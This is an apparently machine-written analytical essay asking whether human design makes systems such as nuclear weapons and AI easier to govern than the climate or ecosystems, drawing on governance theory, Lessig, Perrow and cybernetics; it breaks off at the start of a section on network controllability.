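# Whether Governability Depends on Human Design of the Governed System

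## What makes a system governable, and what does it mean to say that people designed it?

Governability is how far people can steer a system toward goals they have chosen. It depends on the system, the people who govern it and how they interact. The design claim is that human design makes a system easier to govern. Its supporters usually contrast nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI), which engineers made and could have made differently or not at all, with the climate or a coral reef, which nobody designed. On this view, nuclear weapons and AI should be easier to govern.

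Nuclear weapons are bombs and warheads that release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and nine states have them. AI is software that performs tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. The leading AI systems acquire their abilities by training on huge amounts of data, and programmers do not write out their behaviour rule by rule. The climate is the long-run pattern of weather, and people have warmed it mainly by burning fossil fuels. An ecosystem, such as a lake or a forest, is a community of living things and its physical surroundings.

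### Governability and the traits that lower it

The fullest account of governability comes from interactive governance theory, which studies how states, businesses and citizens' groups jointly steer a society. Much of it grew out of the study of fisheries. Kooiman, Bavinck and colleagues (2008), in *Interactive Governance and Governability*, define governability as the overall capacity for governance of any societal entity or system, and divide that entity into three parts. The system-to-be-governed consists of the people, things and natural processes that governance is meant to influence. The governing system consists of the institutions, rules and instruments used to steer them. Governance interactions between the two include consultation, protest and partnership as well as enforcement.

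Jentoft (2007), in *Limits of governability*, calls governability a function of these parts, which one can write as

G = f(S, R, I)

where S is the system-to-be-governed, R the governing system and I their interaction. Nobody has worked out what f is, so the formula yields no numbers. It does make plain that facts about S alone never settle G, and the design claim is a claim about S. Nor does G stay put. Kooiman and colleagues expect it to shift with events inside and outside the system, so that an arrangement which works in one decade or on one coast may fail in another.

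S also rarely consists of only one kind of thing. In a fishery, it includes the fish and the people who catch them, and Jentoft points out that governors can affect the fish only through the people.

Certain traits of S lower governability. Kooiman and colleagues name diversity, complexity and dynamics, and add that governors must also consider scale. *Interactive governance and governability* (Kooiman 2016) lists all four as major variables. Jentoft's list replaces scale with vulnerability. A tropical coastal fishery has all five traits. Diversity is the number of parts and the differences among them. The fishery has many species and several habitats, and families in small boats work the same water as trawler crews. Complexity comes from the links among the parts. Fish eat one another, so a limit on one catch can alter several others, and stocks also respond to temperature and salinity.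 Dynamics is change over time, which may be sudden, delayed or irreversible, as when a tsunami or a new shrimp-farming industry remakes a coast. Scale is the range of distances and times over which all this happens, and a stock may move far outside the waters its managers control. Vulnerability is how easily the system suffers lasting harm. It makes mistakes harder to correct, because a regulator who has wiped out a spawning ground cannot try a different policy there.

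Jentoft matches each trait with something governors must supply. Diversity requires sensitivity to local conditions, complexity requires including many interests at once, dynamics require flexibility, and vulnerability requires caution. These demands conflict when, for example, differences between villages are a reason to let each manage its own water, but the links between them call for coordination from above. A system that scores high on several traits is therefore harder to govern than its separate difficulties would suggest.

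Jentoft then adds a premise on which the dispute about design depends. The traits of the system-to-be-governed "must be taken largely as they are", whereas people choose and plan the governing system. If a fisheries ministry's quota office fits badly with the food web, the office has to change, because the ministry cannot reorganise the food web.

The design claim amounts to denying this premise for artefacts. If somebody specified a machine's properties, they also chose its complexity and fragility. A government that finds the machine hard to regulate can therefore demand a different one, an option the fisheries ministry lacks.

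Jentoft does not hold the premise strictly, so the denial is less dramatic than it looks. Governors may sometimes seek to change the traits, and Jentoft grants that a less diverse, complex, dynamic and vulnerable system would be easier to control. A reef and a reactor then differ in degree. The remaining questions are how much of S is open to choice, what people would have to give up to change it, and who chooses.

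Comparing fish farming with wild fisheries is directly relevant here because a fish farm is in effect a fishery that people have built. In *Assessing Governability in Capture Fisheries, Aquaculture and Coastal Zones*, Chuenpagdee, Kooiman and Pullin (2008) rated wild-catch fisheries, fish farming and coastal zones on a verbal scale from very low to very high. They judged farming the most governable of the three overall, but on the traits alone they rated it low and wild fisheries moderate. Farmers raise more than 400 species of fish and invertebrates, hatching and fattening often take place at different sites under different managers, and disease or toxic algae can kill whole stocks. In their account, farming ranks above the others overall because its operators generally own it.

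If that is right, building the system did not simplify it, and the gain came from having an identifiable person in charge. The evidence is thin, though, because the ratings are three experts' judgements of whole sectors. Song, Johnsen and Morrison's *Reconstructing Governability* calls the exercise impressionistic.

Song and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to the theory. They argue that a full assessment would have to examine an enormous list of variables, and that no one has explained how to combine the findings. They also object to sorting people into governors and governed before looking at what those people do, which makes little sense for a remote island community that governs itself. They propose treating governability as a temporary result of interactions between governors and governed. In their view, governors have capacity only to the extent that others respond to them,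 and governors partly construct what they govern. Fishing quotas, for example, recast fishers as full-time entrepreneurs who manage capital and crew, and in Norway the fishers who remained gradually accepted the new practices.

This means that people can make a wild fishery governable with licences, zones and censuses without changing the fish, which counts against the design claim. But the approach identifies governability only after the event, so it is of limited help in comparing warheads with reefs in advance, and Song and colleagues concede that it is weak at generating policy recommendations. The three-part scheme is still better for that comparison, as long as its ratings are not treated as measurements.

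### Three meanings of "human-made"

"Designed by people" is no simpler to define than "governable". People have shaped warheads, languages and the warming climate in different ways.

A warhead is human-made in the sense that designers specified it. Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology and early AI, wrote in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996) that natural phenomena have an air of necessity, while artificial ones have an air of contingency because they might have been quite different in other circumstances. He cautioned that artefacts still obey natural law, so an aircraft designer can choose the wing but has no say over gravity. He also noted that people put artificial things together "not always or usually with full forethought", so being artificial is a weaker condition than being designed. In the strict sense, a designed system is one whose relevant properties somebody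 specified and could have specified differently. A traffic jam is not designed in this sense, because nobody specified it, even though car makers specified the cars' engines and brakes.

People make languages without designing them. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), Adam Ferguson, a philosopher of the Scottish Enlightenment, observed that nations stumble upon establishments which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The economist Friedrich Hayek built a social theory around this line. In *Reason and Evolution* (1973), he blamed the ancient Greeks for a confusion that lasted two thousand years. They divided the world into the natural and the artificial, and so confused whether a thing results from human action with whether it results from human design. A hammer results from both, and a mountain from neither. A language results from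 action but not design, so one writer could call it artificial and another natural, and each would be right by their own test. Such patterns are emergent orders. Markets are Hayek's favourite example, and trained neural networks may be another.

People can deliberately produce an emergent order without controlling its details. Nobody can build a crystal by placing its molecules one at a time, but a chemist can set up the conditions in which one forms. The chemist then controls the crystal's general character but not where a given molecule ends up. Hayek, in *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964, reprinted 1981), held that this indirect method produces orders far more complex than anyone could assemble by hand, but sacrifices control over the detail. He was arguing against central economic planning, though the distinction does not depend on his politics. People can therefore make something on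 purpose, and know exactly how they set the process going, without having decided what the product would be like in the respects that a regulator cares about.

The climate is human-made in a third sense, as a natural process that people have altered. Unlike emergent orders such as languages and markets, it would continue if people disappeared, under the same physics as before but warmer than it would otherwise have been. People have some leverage over the change they caused, since they can stop doing whatever caused it. But they have no specification to edit, because no one chose how ice sheets and oceans respond to added carbon dioxide.

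Few real systems are entirely designed or entirely undesigned. Simon counted maize and cattle as artefacts of human ingenuity and thought a ploughed field no more a part of nature than an asphalted street, "and no less". Engineers specified the warheads in a nuclear arsenal in detail, but no one designed the rivalry between states that the arsenal is part of. Rather than asking whether people designed a system, it is often more useful to ask which of its properties they designed, and whether those are the ones that make it hard to govern.

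### Making, behaviour and use

"Governing" a technology is also ambiguous. It can mean controlling whether the technology gets made, how it behaves once it exists, or what people do with it. A government can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, it could put an excellent lock on every warhead and still build far too many warheads.

| System | Whether it exists | How it behaves | What people do with it |
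|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States can decline to build them, or dismantle them | Engineers can add locks and safety devices | Leaders decide on deployment, threats and firing |
| AI | Developers can decline to train or release a model | Developers shape it through training and outside controls | Users and governments choose the tasks |
| Climate | Nobody has this choice | Physics sets the response to what people emit | People use the air as a dump for waste gases |
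| Ecosystems | People can destroy them and sometimes restore them | Species and their surroundings set most of it | People fish, log, farm and protect |

Human design makes the clearest difference to the middle two columns of the table, existence and behaviour. People can choose whether to build a warhead, but they have to accept that there is an atmosphere. The difference between made and natural things largely disappears for use, because governing use means governing human conduct, which no engineer specified in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, in discussing central planning, quotes a passage in which Adam Smith mocks the planner who arranges people like pieces on a chessboard and forgets that every piece has "a principle of motion of its own". Smith's complaint applies to generals and AI users as much as to fishers.

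### Three forms of the design claim

The strong form of the design claim is that design is sufficient for governability, meaning that if people designed a system, people can steer it toward the goals they choose. A single designed system that nobody can steer would refute this. Hayek noted in *Reason and Evolution* that an engineer who wants to be sure of the intended result needs all the relevant data and full power over the materials. There is reason to expect designed systems that nobody can steer, because designers seldom have both once a product is in use.

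The more modest, comparative claim is that of two otherwise similar systems, the designed one will be easier to govern. This claim depends on which traits are held equal. If the two systems must match in diversity, complexity, dynamics, scale and vulnerability, design can help only in some other way, for instance because blueprints exist or a manufacturer can be held responsible. The ratings of fish farms suggest that design does help in such ways, since ownership counts for more than simplicity. If the traits may differ, design can also help by letting engineers choose a simpler or sturdier system to begin with. This makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test, because any advantage might come from simplicity, which some undesigned systems also have.

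The weak form is only the claim that design opens options that nature does not. At some point, somebody could have given the system properties that would have made it easier to govern. This can be true even if the designer never considered governability or had good commercial or military reasons to choose otherwise, and even if the option closed years before anyone thought of governing the system. The weak form can still be false of a particular system, if nobody was ever in a position to specify the properties that make it hard to govern.

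None of the three forms makes design necessary for governability. Someone can accept even the strong form and still think people can govern a fishery well.

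## Why would a designed system be easier to govern?

People who defend the design claim give at least six reasons for it, often several at once. Separating these reasons is useful because each depends on different facts.

| Argument | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| People can change a design | Somebody can alter the troublesome property, the system still does its job afterwards, and users accept the new version |
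| Makers know what they made | Their knowledge covers how the thing behaves in use, and regulators can get hold of it |
| Few makers or scarce inputs give governments a place to intervene | The thing stays hard to make, and nobody can easily go around the few suppliers |
| Courts and regulators can hold a maker responsible | The maker is identifiable, within reach of the law and able to prevent the harm |
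| People can leave the thing unbuilt or switch it off | Nobody else builds it anyway, and not too much depends on it |
| Engineers can build in means of inspection | The readings are hard to fake, and users cannot strip the device out |

### A network without a nature

The American law professor Lawrence Lessig set out the argument from changeable design in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) and repeated it with newer examples in the second edition, *Code version 2.0* (2006). He was arguing against a belief, common in the 1990s, that governments could pass laws about the internet but that the network was by nature beyond their control.

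Lessig answered that the internet has no nature. It runs on code, his word for both its software and hardware, and people made all of it. In an earlier talk, *Governance* (1998), he compared building the internet to writing new laws of nature, and asked why the public should have no say in them.

He uses the term "is-ism" for the mistake of confusing how something is with how it must be. He thinks most people make it because they know too little about networks to imagine different ones. He argues that the public should demand that technology serve the values it cares about, and engineers should have to show why it cannot. That is a reasonable rule for a public hearing, but it assumes that technology is easy to change without proving it.

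As evidence, Lessig compares two university networks of the mid-1990s. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a socket in the wall and use the internet anonymously. The provost, free-speech scholar Geoffrey Stone, had decided to permit anonymous communication because the US Constitution gives people the same right against the government. At Harvard, only machines that members of the university had registered could connect. Harvard monitored what each machine did, and users had to sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring. Harvard could therefore enforce rules about online conduct much more easily than Chicago could.

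A system can be designed to supply the information that officials need to enforce rules. To enforce a ban on children viewing pornography online, for example, Pennsylvania would need to know whether a user is a child, whether the user is in the state and what the user is looking at. The early internet supplied none of these facts. Harvard's network added identification on top of the internet's ordinary protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data, so a network could identify its users and still use the internet.

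Companies sometimes discovered under pressure that they could change their systems to meet a government's demands. In the mid-1990s, Bavaria told the online service CompuServe to remove pornography from its servers or its executives would be punished. CompuServe objected that it could only remove the material for all its customers worldwide, but it then devised a filter that worked country by country.

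These cases are good evidence that a system's governability depends on how it is designed. They are weaker evidence that human design itself makes a system easier to govern, because people designed both university networks, and Chicago deliberately chose the one that was harder to govern. Chicago's case supports only the weak form of the claim, which is that the university could have had a different network because people design networks.

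### Regulating behaviour by regulating machines

Lessig lists four things that constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, by which he means the physical or technical layout of the place where they act. Law can target behaviour directly or change one of the other three. To reduce thefts of car radios, a legislature could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could program each radio to work in only one car. The second approach may well cost less, is less barbaric, and works even if the police never catch anyone.

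A government that finds some behaviour hard to regulate can therefore start by regulating the technology. Lessig calls this the "regulatory two-step". London, for example, wanted fewer cars in its centre. It required number plates that cameras could read, installed the cameras, and from February 2003 charged most drivers £5 a day. After 18 months, traffic in the zone had fallen by 15% and delays by 32%.

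The US Congress used the same method on telephone networks. A call used to occupy a fixed circuit, so the police knew which wire to tap. Newer networks split calls into packets of data that take whatever route is most efficient at the time. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires companies to design their networks so that the police can still listen.

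The method sometimes fails. In the 1990s the Clinton administration wanted people to use encryption with a back door that the government could open, usually with a court order. It subsidised a device called the Clipper chip in the hope that the cheapest product would become the standard. Critics distrusted the quality of the code and the secrecy of its development. Although the government had the design it wanted, it could not get people to adopt it, and the plan collapsed.

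Lessig nevertheless expected the internet to become much easier to regulate, largely because businesses wanted that too. Online shops need to know who is paying them. *Our Conflict of Cyber-Visions* (2009), part of a Cato Unbound debate held ten years after the first edition, quotes him as saying that those who controlled the code had reasons to increase their own control, and that government control would grow as a by-product. He thought this control could be useful without being perfect, just as locks are useful even though burglars can pick them.

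People who live with a design may find it hard to tell that anyone is governing them, and so hard to object. Drivers can see that somebody put a speed bump in the road, but other controls are easier to mistake for facts of life. After the US Supreme Court struck down racial restrictions in property deeds in 1948, local governments separated neighbourhoods with highways and railway tracks, and the segregation that followed looked like private choice.

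### Who gets to change the design?

Lessig's most important qualification is that open code is harder to govern. Anyone can read open code and, in the software projects he has in mind, modify it. In 1996 Netscape, which made a popular web browser, released a protocol for secure online transactions, and French officials wanted a version that they could crack. Lessig argues that agreeing to this would have achieved little once the browser was open code, because other programmers could have written a replacement without the weakness and users would have preferred it. Telephone customers, by contrast, have to take whatever dial tone the company gives them.

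He concludes that open code is harder to regulate than closed code, though only as a matter of degree. Severe penalties still produce some compliance. Most users can't rewrite a browser themselves, so they depend on programmers who are able and legally free to do it for them.

If users can change a system's design, they can undo the changes a regulator requires, which is a problem for the argument that designed systems are easier to govern because they can be changed. A regulator needs a design that the maker can alter but users cannot. Telephone networks were like that in 1994, when a few companies ran them. Lessig's best examples are therefore persuasive largely because the systems had few makers.

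Lessig makes another, less explicit exception for the internet's core protocols. He treats them as fixed, since requiring different ones would break the network, and proposes to regulate only what people add or connect to them. People designed those protocols too, and could once have designed them differently, but they are now subject to lock-in, which occurs when a technology becomes too costly or too embedded to change or abandon.

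In *What Larry Doesn't Get*, the law professor David Post (2000) agrees that people make code and that code regulates its users, but he disputes that it should therefore be centrally planned. He compares code to English, which is also a human product and an emergent order in Hayek's sense. Its grammar and vocabulary shape what speakers can easily say, yet no ministry plans it or should. Post would like much of the internet to develop in the same way. He defends a blacklist of internet providers that tolerated junk email. Other providers could choose to block all mail from the listed companies, and no legislature was involved. Lessig thought that vigilantes should not make such policy.

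That part of the quarrel is mostly about what governments should do, so Post's factual objection matters more here. Lessig assumes that as code writing becomes commercial, a few large companies will come to dominate it, and governments can then pressure them. Post saw no reason to expect this, because new websites and architectures were appearing all the time and users could leave any they found too controlling. Later figures gave Lessig some support. Mayer-Schonberger (2008), in *Demystifying Lessig*, reports that Microsoft had 72% of the browser market in August 2008 and that Cisco had an estimated 60% or more of the market for the internet's core routers. Lessig and Post disagree about how many people would keep making the code, but both accept that people made it.

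Mayer-Schonberger instead complains that Lessig treats influence as running one way, from markets to technology to society. His counterexample is the cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser. Netscape's engineers meant cookies to disappear when the user closed the browser, but online shops worked out how to make them last, which alarmed privacy experts and some of the engineers. In 1997 the engineers published a new standard that gave users more information about cookies, and added controls to the browsers. The design was changeable, but the engineers shared the power to change it with the shops that used it.

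Thierer (2009), in *Cato Unbound Debate Lessig's Code at Ten Part 3 Thierer Response*, called Lessig's forecasts largely unwarranted. Lessig had conceded that some had not come true yet, and suggested that it might take a catastrophic computer attack to create the political will for the rest. If Lessig was wrong, he was wrong about what companies and governments would choose to do, which would not show that the network could not have been built for control. Even Post, in *Lessig's "Code" at 10* (2009), called the idea that code is law profound.

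### Technologies that leave little to redesign

Harvard could add identification to its network and the network would still work. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that some technologies do not allow this kind of adjustment.

Winner accepted that many technologies leave their designers a choice. His best-known example is the bridges over Long Island's parkways. He reported that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on public transport. Lessig repeats the story, but the sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed it in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), partly because the rules already kept buses off the parkways. Whatever Moses intended, engineers could have built the bridges higher without obstructing cars.

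Winner argued that other technologies require a particular social order, or at least fit one far better than others. His clearest case was the atomic bomb, which is so destructive that democracies and dictatorships alike have to keep it under a strict, centralised chain of command. A different design would make little difference, so the choice that matters is whether to have the bomb at all.

Claims like this deserve some suspicion, because people often describe a hierarchy as necessary when it is merely familiar. Friedrich Engels, whom Winner discusses, thought a cotton mill could not run without this kind of authority, but worker-run factories are a reason to doubt that. The claim is much stronger for the bomb, because it is hard to imagine a safe way to let many people decide independently whether to set one off.

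Winner was describing the order that a bomb imposes on the state that owns it, not arguing that nuclear weapons are ungovernable. A strict chain of command may even help a government control its own arsenal. But his example shows a limit to the argument that designed systems are easier to govern because people can change the design. Engineers can make a warhead smaller or less likely to explode by accident, but they cannot make it harmless without defeating its purpose, since people want it for its destructive power. Redesign works best when the dangerous property is separate from the useful one, as anonymity was separate from the ability to carry email.

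Winner also thought that people have the most freedom over a technology when they first introduce it, before equipment, investment and habit build up around it. The core protocols of the internet are an example. They have no property as fixed as the bomb's destructiveness, but too many other things now rely on them for people to change them easily.

### Knowledge, choke points, blame, abstention and inspection

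According to the argument from makers' knowledge, a designed system is easier to govern because its maker has blueprints. A fisheries ministry has to discover how a food web works, whereas the regulator of a machine can ask the manufacturer for drawings and test results. This helps only if the manufacturer knows how the machine behaves in use, which is often doubtful for complicated systems. The regulator or the public must also have access to that knowledge. The FBI's Carnivore software searched email traffic for the messages of a named suspect. The vendor knew what the code did, but Lessig notes that its contract allowed it to keep the code secret, so outsiders could not check that the software collected only what a judge had approved.

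A system is also easier to govern when it has few makers, because a government that cannot watch every telephone user can still inspect a few telephone companies. US controls on encryption software never stopped determined programmers from finding it online, but they slowed its spread in ordinary software because companies such as Netscape and IBM would not sell products that broke the law. Scarce inputs can have a similar effect. A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and other governments can try to track or withhold the material and the equipment for making it. The advantage disappears once people can do without the companies or inputs that a government controls. Lessig expected file-sharing to survive even if the music industry closed every company that supported it, because the protocols were public and volunteers could keep the networks running.

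Holding someone responsible for harm gives them a reason to prevent it. A manufacturer that has to pay for injuries will look for ways to avoid them, and the regulator does not need to know those ways in advance. Chuenpagdee and colleagues found a similar advantage in fish farms, which generally have owners. But the person who pays does not have to be the designer. Lessig suggested making card companies bear the full cost of online fraud whenever they processed a payment without proper identification. The companies could reduce the fraud even though they had designed neither it nor the internet. Whether the law can treat the developer of an AI model this way is a harder question.

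The option of not building a system is most valuable when redesigning it would help least, as with the atom bomb in Winner's example. But if a rival is likely to build it anyway, a government may not feel free to abstain. Switching off an existing system is even harder because people have come to rely on it. Dismantling a weapon also leaves people with the knowledge to make another.

Means of inspection, such as meters, seals, logs and London's camera-readable number plates, are usually cheaper to include at the start than to add later, which gives designed systems an advantage. But a device that lets officials look inside can make a product less attractive or less secure. In 1998 the network company Cisco announced a router that would encrypt internet traffic but had a switch to turn the encryption off so that the authorities could collect readable traffic. A customer who wants privacy has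 good reason to buy a different router if one is available.

### Which arguments are really about design?

Two of the six arguments, changeable design and makers' knowledge, depend on design in the strict sense. Without a specification, there is nothing to revise and the makers have no special knowledge to share. The argument from inspection depends on design in part. Only a designer can build instruments into a system from the start, but others can add them later, as fisheries managers do when they put tracking devices on boats and tags on fish.

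If people make a thing, they can also choose not to make it, even if they could never have specified how it would turn out, as with Hayek's crystals.

The arguments from few makers, scarce inputs and responsibility depend on how many people control the system or its supplies and whether the law can reach them, not on whether the system was designed. A government can inspect and fine the single owner of a lake, but it may have no one to inspect or fine when open-source software has thousands of anonymous contributors, even though people wrote every line.

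## Are designed systems easier to predict and steer?

The argument that people best understand what they make goes back at least to the seventeenth century. In *Six Lessons to the Professors of the Mathematics* (1656), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that people can prove things in geometry because they draw its figures themselves, and in political philosophy because "we make the commonwealth ourselves". He held that physicists can only reason back from effects to possible causes, because no person made the natural world. The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico generalized this idea in 1710, arguing that the true and the made are interchangeable. In *The New Science*, first published in 1725, he concluded that people can understand laws and nations, which they made, in a way that only God can understand nature.

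Geometry suits the principle that makers know what they make, because a circle has only the properties that follow from its definition. But even in mathematics, makers may not know what they have made. People defined prime numbers more than two thousand years ago and are still discovering how they behave. Makers of physical things know even less, because steel rusts and cracks even if no one designed it to.

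Vico thought that people pursuing their own narrow ends had built nations with institutions that nobody intended, which makes nations emergent orders. He believed that scholars could still understand nations because scholars share the human mind that produced them. This kind of understanding may help a historian explain why people once obeyed a king, but it is much less useful to an official trying to predict the effects of next year's tax.

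### Risks without a record

Two sociologists came close to arguing that designed systems are harder to predict than natural ones. In *Runaway World* (1999), Anthony Giddens distinguished external risks, such as floods and bad harvests, from manufactured risks, which people create through their growing knowledge and technology. An external risk may surprise a single family, but it strikes a large population regularly enough for insurers to calculate a premium. People have little experience of manufactured risks, so they often do not know what could go wrong, let alone how likely it is. Ulrich Beck had made a similar argument in *Risk Society* (1986). He later proposed the availability of private insurance as a rough test of whether a risk is still calculable, and pointed out that nuclear power fails it.

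Knowing a system's design is indeed no substitute for having a record of its accidents. An engineer can calculate how a valve should behave, but needs data from many valves over many years to learn how often one sticks. But anything new lacks such a record, whether or not people made it. Insurers can price the risk of flying because airlines have operated for decades, while a virus that has just jumped from bats to people has no comparable history. Giddens also counts global warming as a manufactured risk, which groups the climate with reactors, whereas the design claim separates them.

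Beck's insurance test does not separate human-made risks from natural ones either. Floods are natural, and people have recorded them for centuries, but the US Congress set up a federal flood insurance programme in 1968 because private insurers had largely abandoned the market. Flood losses are linked, since one flood can ruin thousands of houses at once, so an insurer cannot rely on premiums from unaffected customers to cover the claims.

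Waiting for a record can also make intervention less effective. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out that the case for a drastic measure can weaken as the evidence improves. Closing a border may stop an epidemic early on, when officials know little about the disease, but achieve almost nothing once they know a lot. Kolt and his coauthors expect some harms from AI to spread in the same way. If so, a regulator of a new technology may have to choose between acting on poor information and acting too late, and the manufacturer's design documents will be only part of the missing information.

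### Accidents in systems that people designed

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some engineered systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because they have complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions mean that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time for anyone to step in.

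Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that normally supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open. Operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room went out, but that meant only that the system had signaled it to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Each of these faults was ordinary, and the engineers understood every component, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

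Safety devices can make a system harder to predict because they add parts that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added as a precaution broke loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

Perrow thought only some designed systems were like this. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it has so much slack that a failure in one department rarely brings down another. The book shows that human design does not guarantee predictability. Nearly all of its cases are systems people built, so it doesn't show that designed systems are less predictable than natural ones.

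Other researchers thought he was too pessimistic. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described American aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres that ran dangerous, closely linked operations with very few serious failures. They credited constant training and a willingness to let junior staff make decisions in an emergency. If they were right, the governing system is part of the explanation, as governability theory would predict.

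Designers often create tight coupling because it saves money. Kolt and colleagues give the example of foundation models, large AI models that developers adapt for many different products. Reusing a model is much cheaper than training a new one, but a defect in the original can then appear in every product built on it, so failures that would have been independent become linked.

### Opponents who change their tactics

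Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, saw a further difference between nature and people. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he described two devils. One is a cunning enemy that will bluff or switch plans to win, and the other is only disorder and ignorance. Scientists struggle against the second. Nature may be hard to understand, but it does not change to defeat a physicist who has worked out a law, whereas a general's or chess player's opponent might change tactics to win.

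People who live under a rule can respond to it in the same way as Wiener's general, as drivers do when they learn where the speed cameras are. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects companies to respond similarly to AI regulation, for instance by splitting up or rebranding a product that would otherwise count as high-risk, without making it much safer. Paz bases this prediction on the theory of complex systems rather than on measurements, but it is plausible given how companies respond to tax law.

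Predictions can also alter what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run that causes the failure, whereas a forecast of rain does not affect the weather. Song and colleagues recount that theorists who applied simple feedback control to societies in the late 1960s found that it did not suit people and organisations that set their own goals and steer themselves.

If Wiener is right, the climate is easier to govern than an arms race in one respect, because the atmosphere will not try to outwit anyone. But his contrast is between agents and everything else, and a warhead in storage, though designed, is no more able to strategize than the atmosphere is.

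### How much variety does a regulator need?

Cybernetics also produced a mathematical limit on regulation. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the law of requisite variety. He used "variety" to mean the number of possible states or actions.

He imagined regulation as a game. A disturbance occurs, the regulator sees what it is and picks a response, and a fixed table gives the outcome for each combination. Suppose there are eight equally likely disturbances and four possible responses. Suppose too that if the regulator always gave the same response, the eight disturbances would produce eight different outcomes.

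A regulator who wants the same outcome every time must then use a different response for each disturbance, because no single response turns two disturbances into the same outcome. That can work for four disturbances at most. The fifth forces the regulator to reuse a response, which brings in a second outcome. With eight disturbances and four responses, there will be at least 8/4 = 2 outcomes. If one measures variety in logarithms, division becomes subtraction, and the law is

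V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In this example, the right-hand side is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, which corresponds to two outcomes. The law gives only a minimum, and an unfavourable table can leave many more outcomes even if the regulator always makes the best move.

One assumption of Ashby's law that matters for governance is that the regulator knows which disturbance has occurred before responding. A regulator with enough possible responses can therefore still fail for lack of information. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report on them, each sending 60 two-bit letters a minute for eight hours a day. The general receives 576,000 bits a day about manoeuvres with a variety of ten million, so even a perfect army could not counter every move.

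The assumption that each disturbance leads to a different outcome is often false, which makes the regulator's task easier. A thick wall, for example, keeps a room at much the same temperature in many kinds of weather. If every outcome appears k times under any one response, Ashby subtracts a further log k from the minimum variety of outcomes. When k is 2, the minimum in the example falls to 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 bits, so four responses may be enough to hold the outcome constant. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this effect buffering, and adds that a bacterium copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

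Governors can also make a system easier to govern by setting a less precise goal. Few of them need exactly the same outcome every time, and if both outcomes in the example are acceptable, four responses are enough.

Ashby stressed that the law "has nothing to do with the properties of matter". It is a fact about tables, so it applies equally to a thermostat, a fisheries ministry and an arms inspector, whether or not people designed the system being regulated. But Ashby described the table as whatever the regulator "has to take for granted", and the governance theorist Jentoft spoke in almost the same terms of a fishery's diversity and complexity. A designer may not have to take the table for granted, because someone who can thicken the wall can increase k, and then even a clumsy regulator may succeed.

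### Must a good regulator be a model?

A second result from cybernetics seems to favour makers more directly. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that anyone who regulates a system well must have a model of it. If that is true, the people who built a system start with an advantage, because they presumably already have a model of it.

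The theorem itself is more modest. In its set-up, the system is in one of several states, the regulator acts, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the same few outcomes keep recurring. Suppose that in some state the best regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could then choose one of them more often, which would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower the entropy, so it could not have been the best. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy. Doing this for every state leaves one fixed action per state. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model.

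Conant and Ashby's definition of a model is broader than what most people mean by the word. It includes a list that pairs each state with an action, even if the list contains no information about how the system works. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says that their paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen". Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition covers systems that use no internal model at all. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a pilot who crashed every plane in the same way would score perfectly. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that the theorem allows equally good regulators that are more complicated and do not fit the definition.

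*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) repairs part of this by defining "model" differently. Under that definition, every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial.

None of these versions requires the regulator or its builder to have built the system. Conant and Ashby expected the mapping to arise sometimes through gradual improvement, without anyone setting out to make a model. Their example is a cow, which keeps its blood temperature steady without an explicit description of the weather.

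The cow also shows why it helps to know causes. Its brain can respond after its blood has cooled, but by then the error has occurred. Its skin can detect cold air and start the response before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby argue that regulation that responds to errors always leaves some variation, whereas regulation that responds to their causes can in principle be perfect. Someone who knows what tends to go wrong can help a regulator act early, whether that person made the system or studies it, as a marine biologist does.

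### How many controls does a network need?

Engineers call a system controllable if suitable inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), asked how many separate inputs this takes for networks of many kinds, from genes to power grids. They began with a simple equation:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

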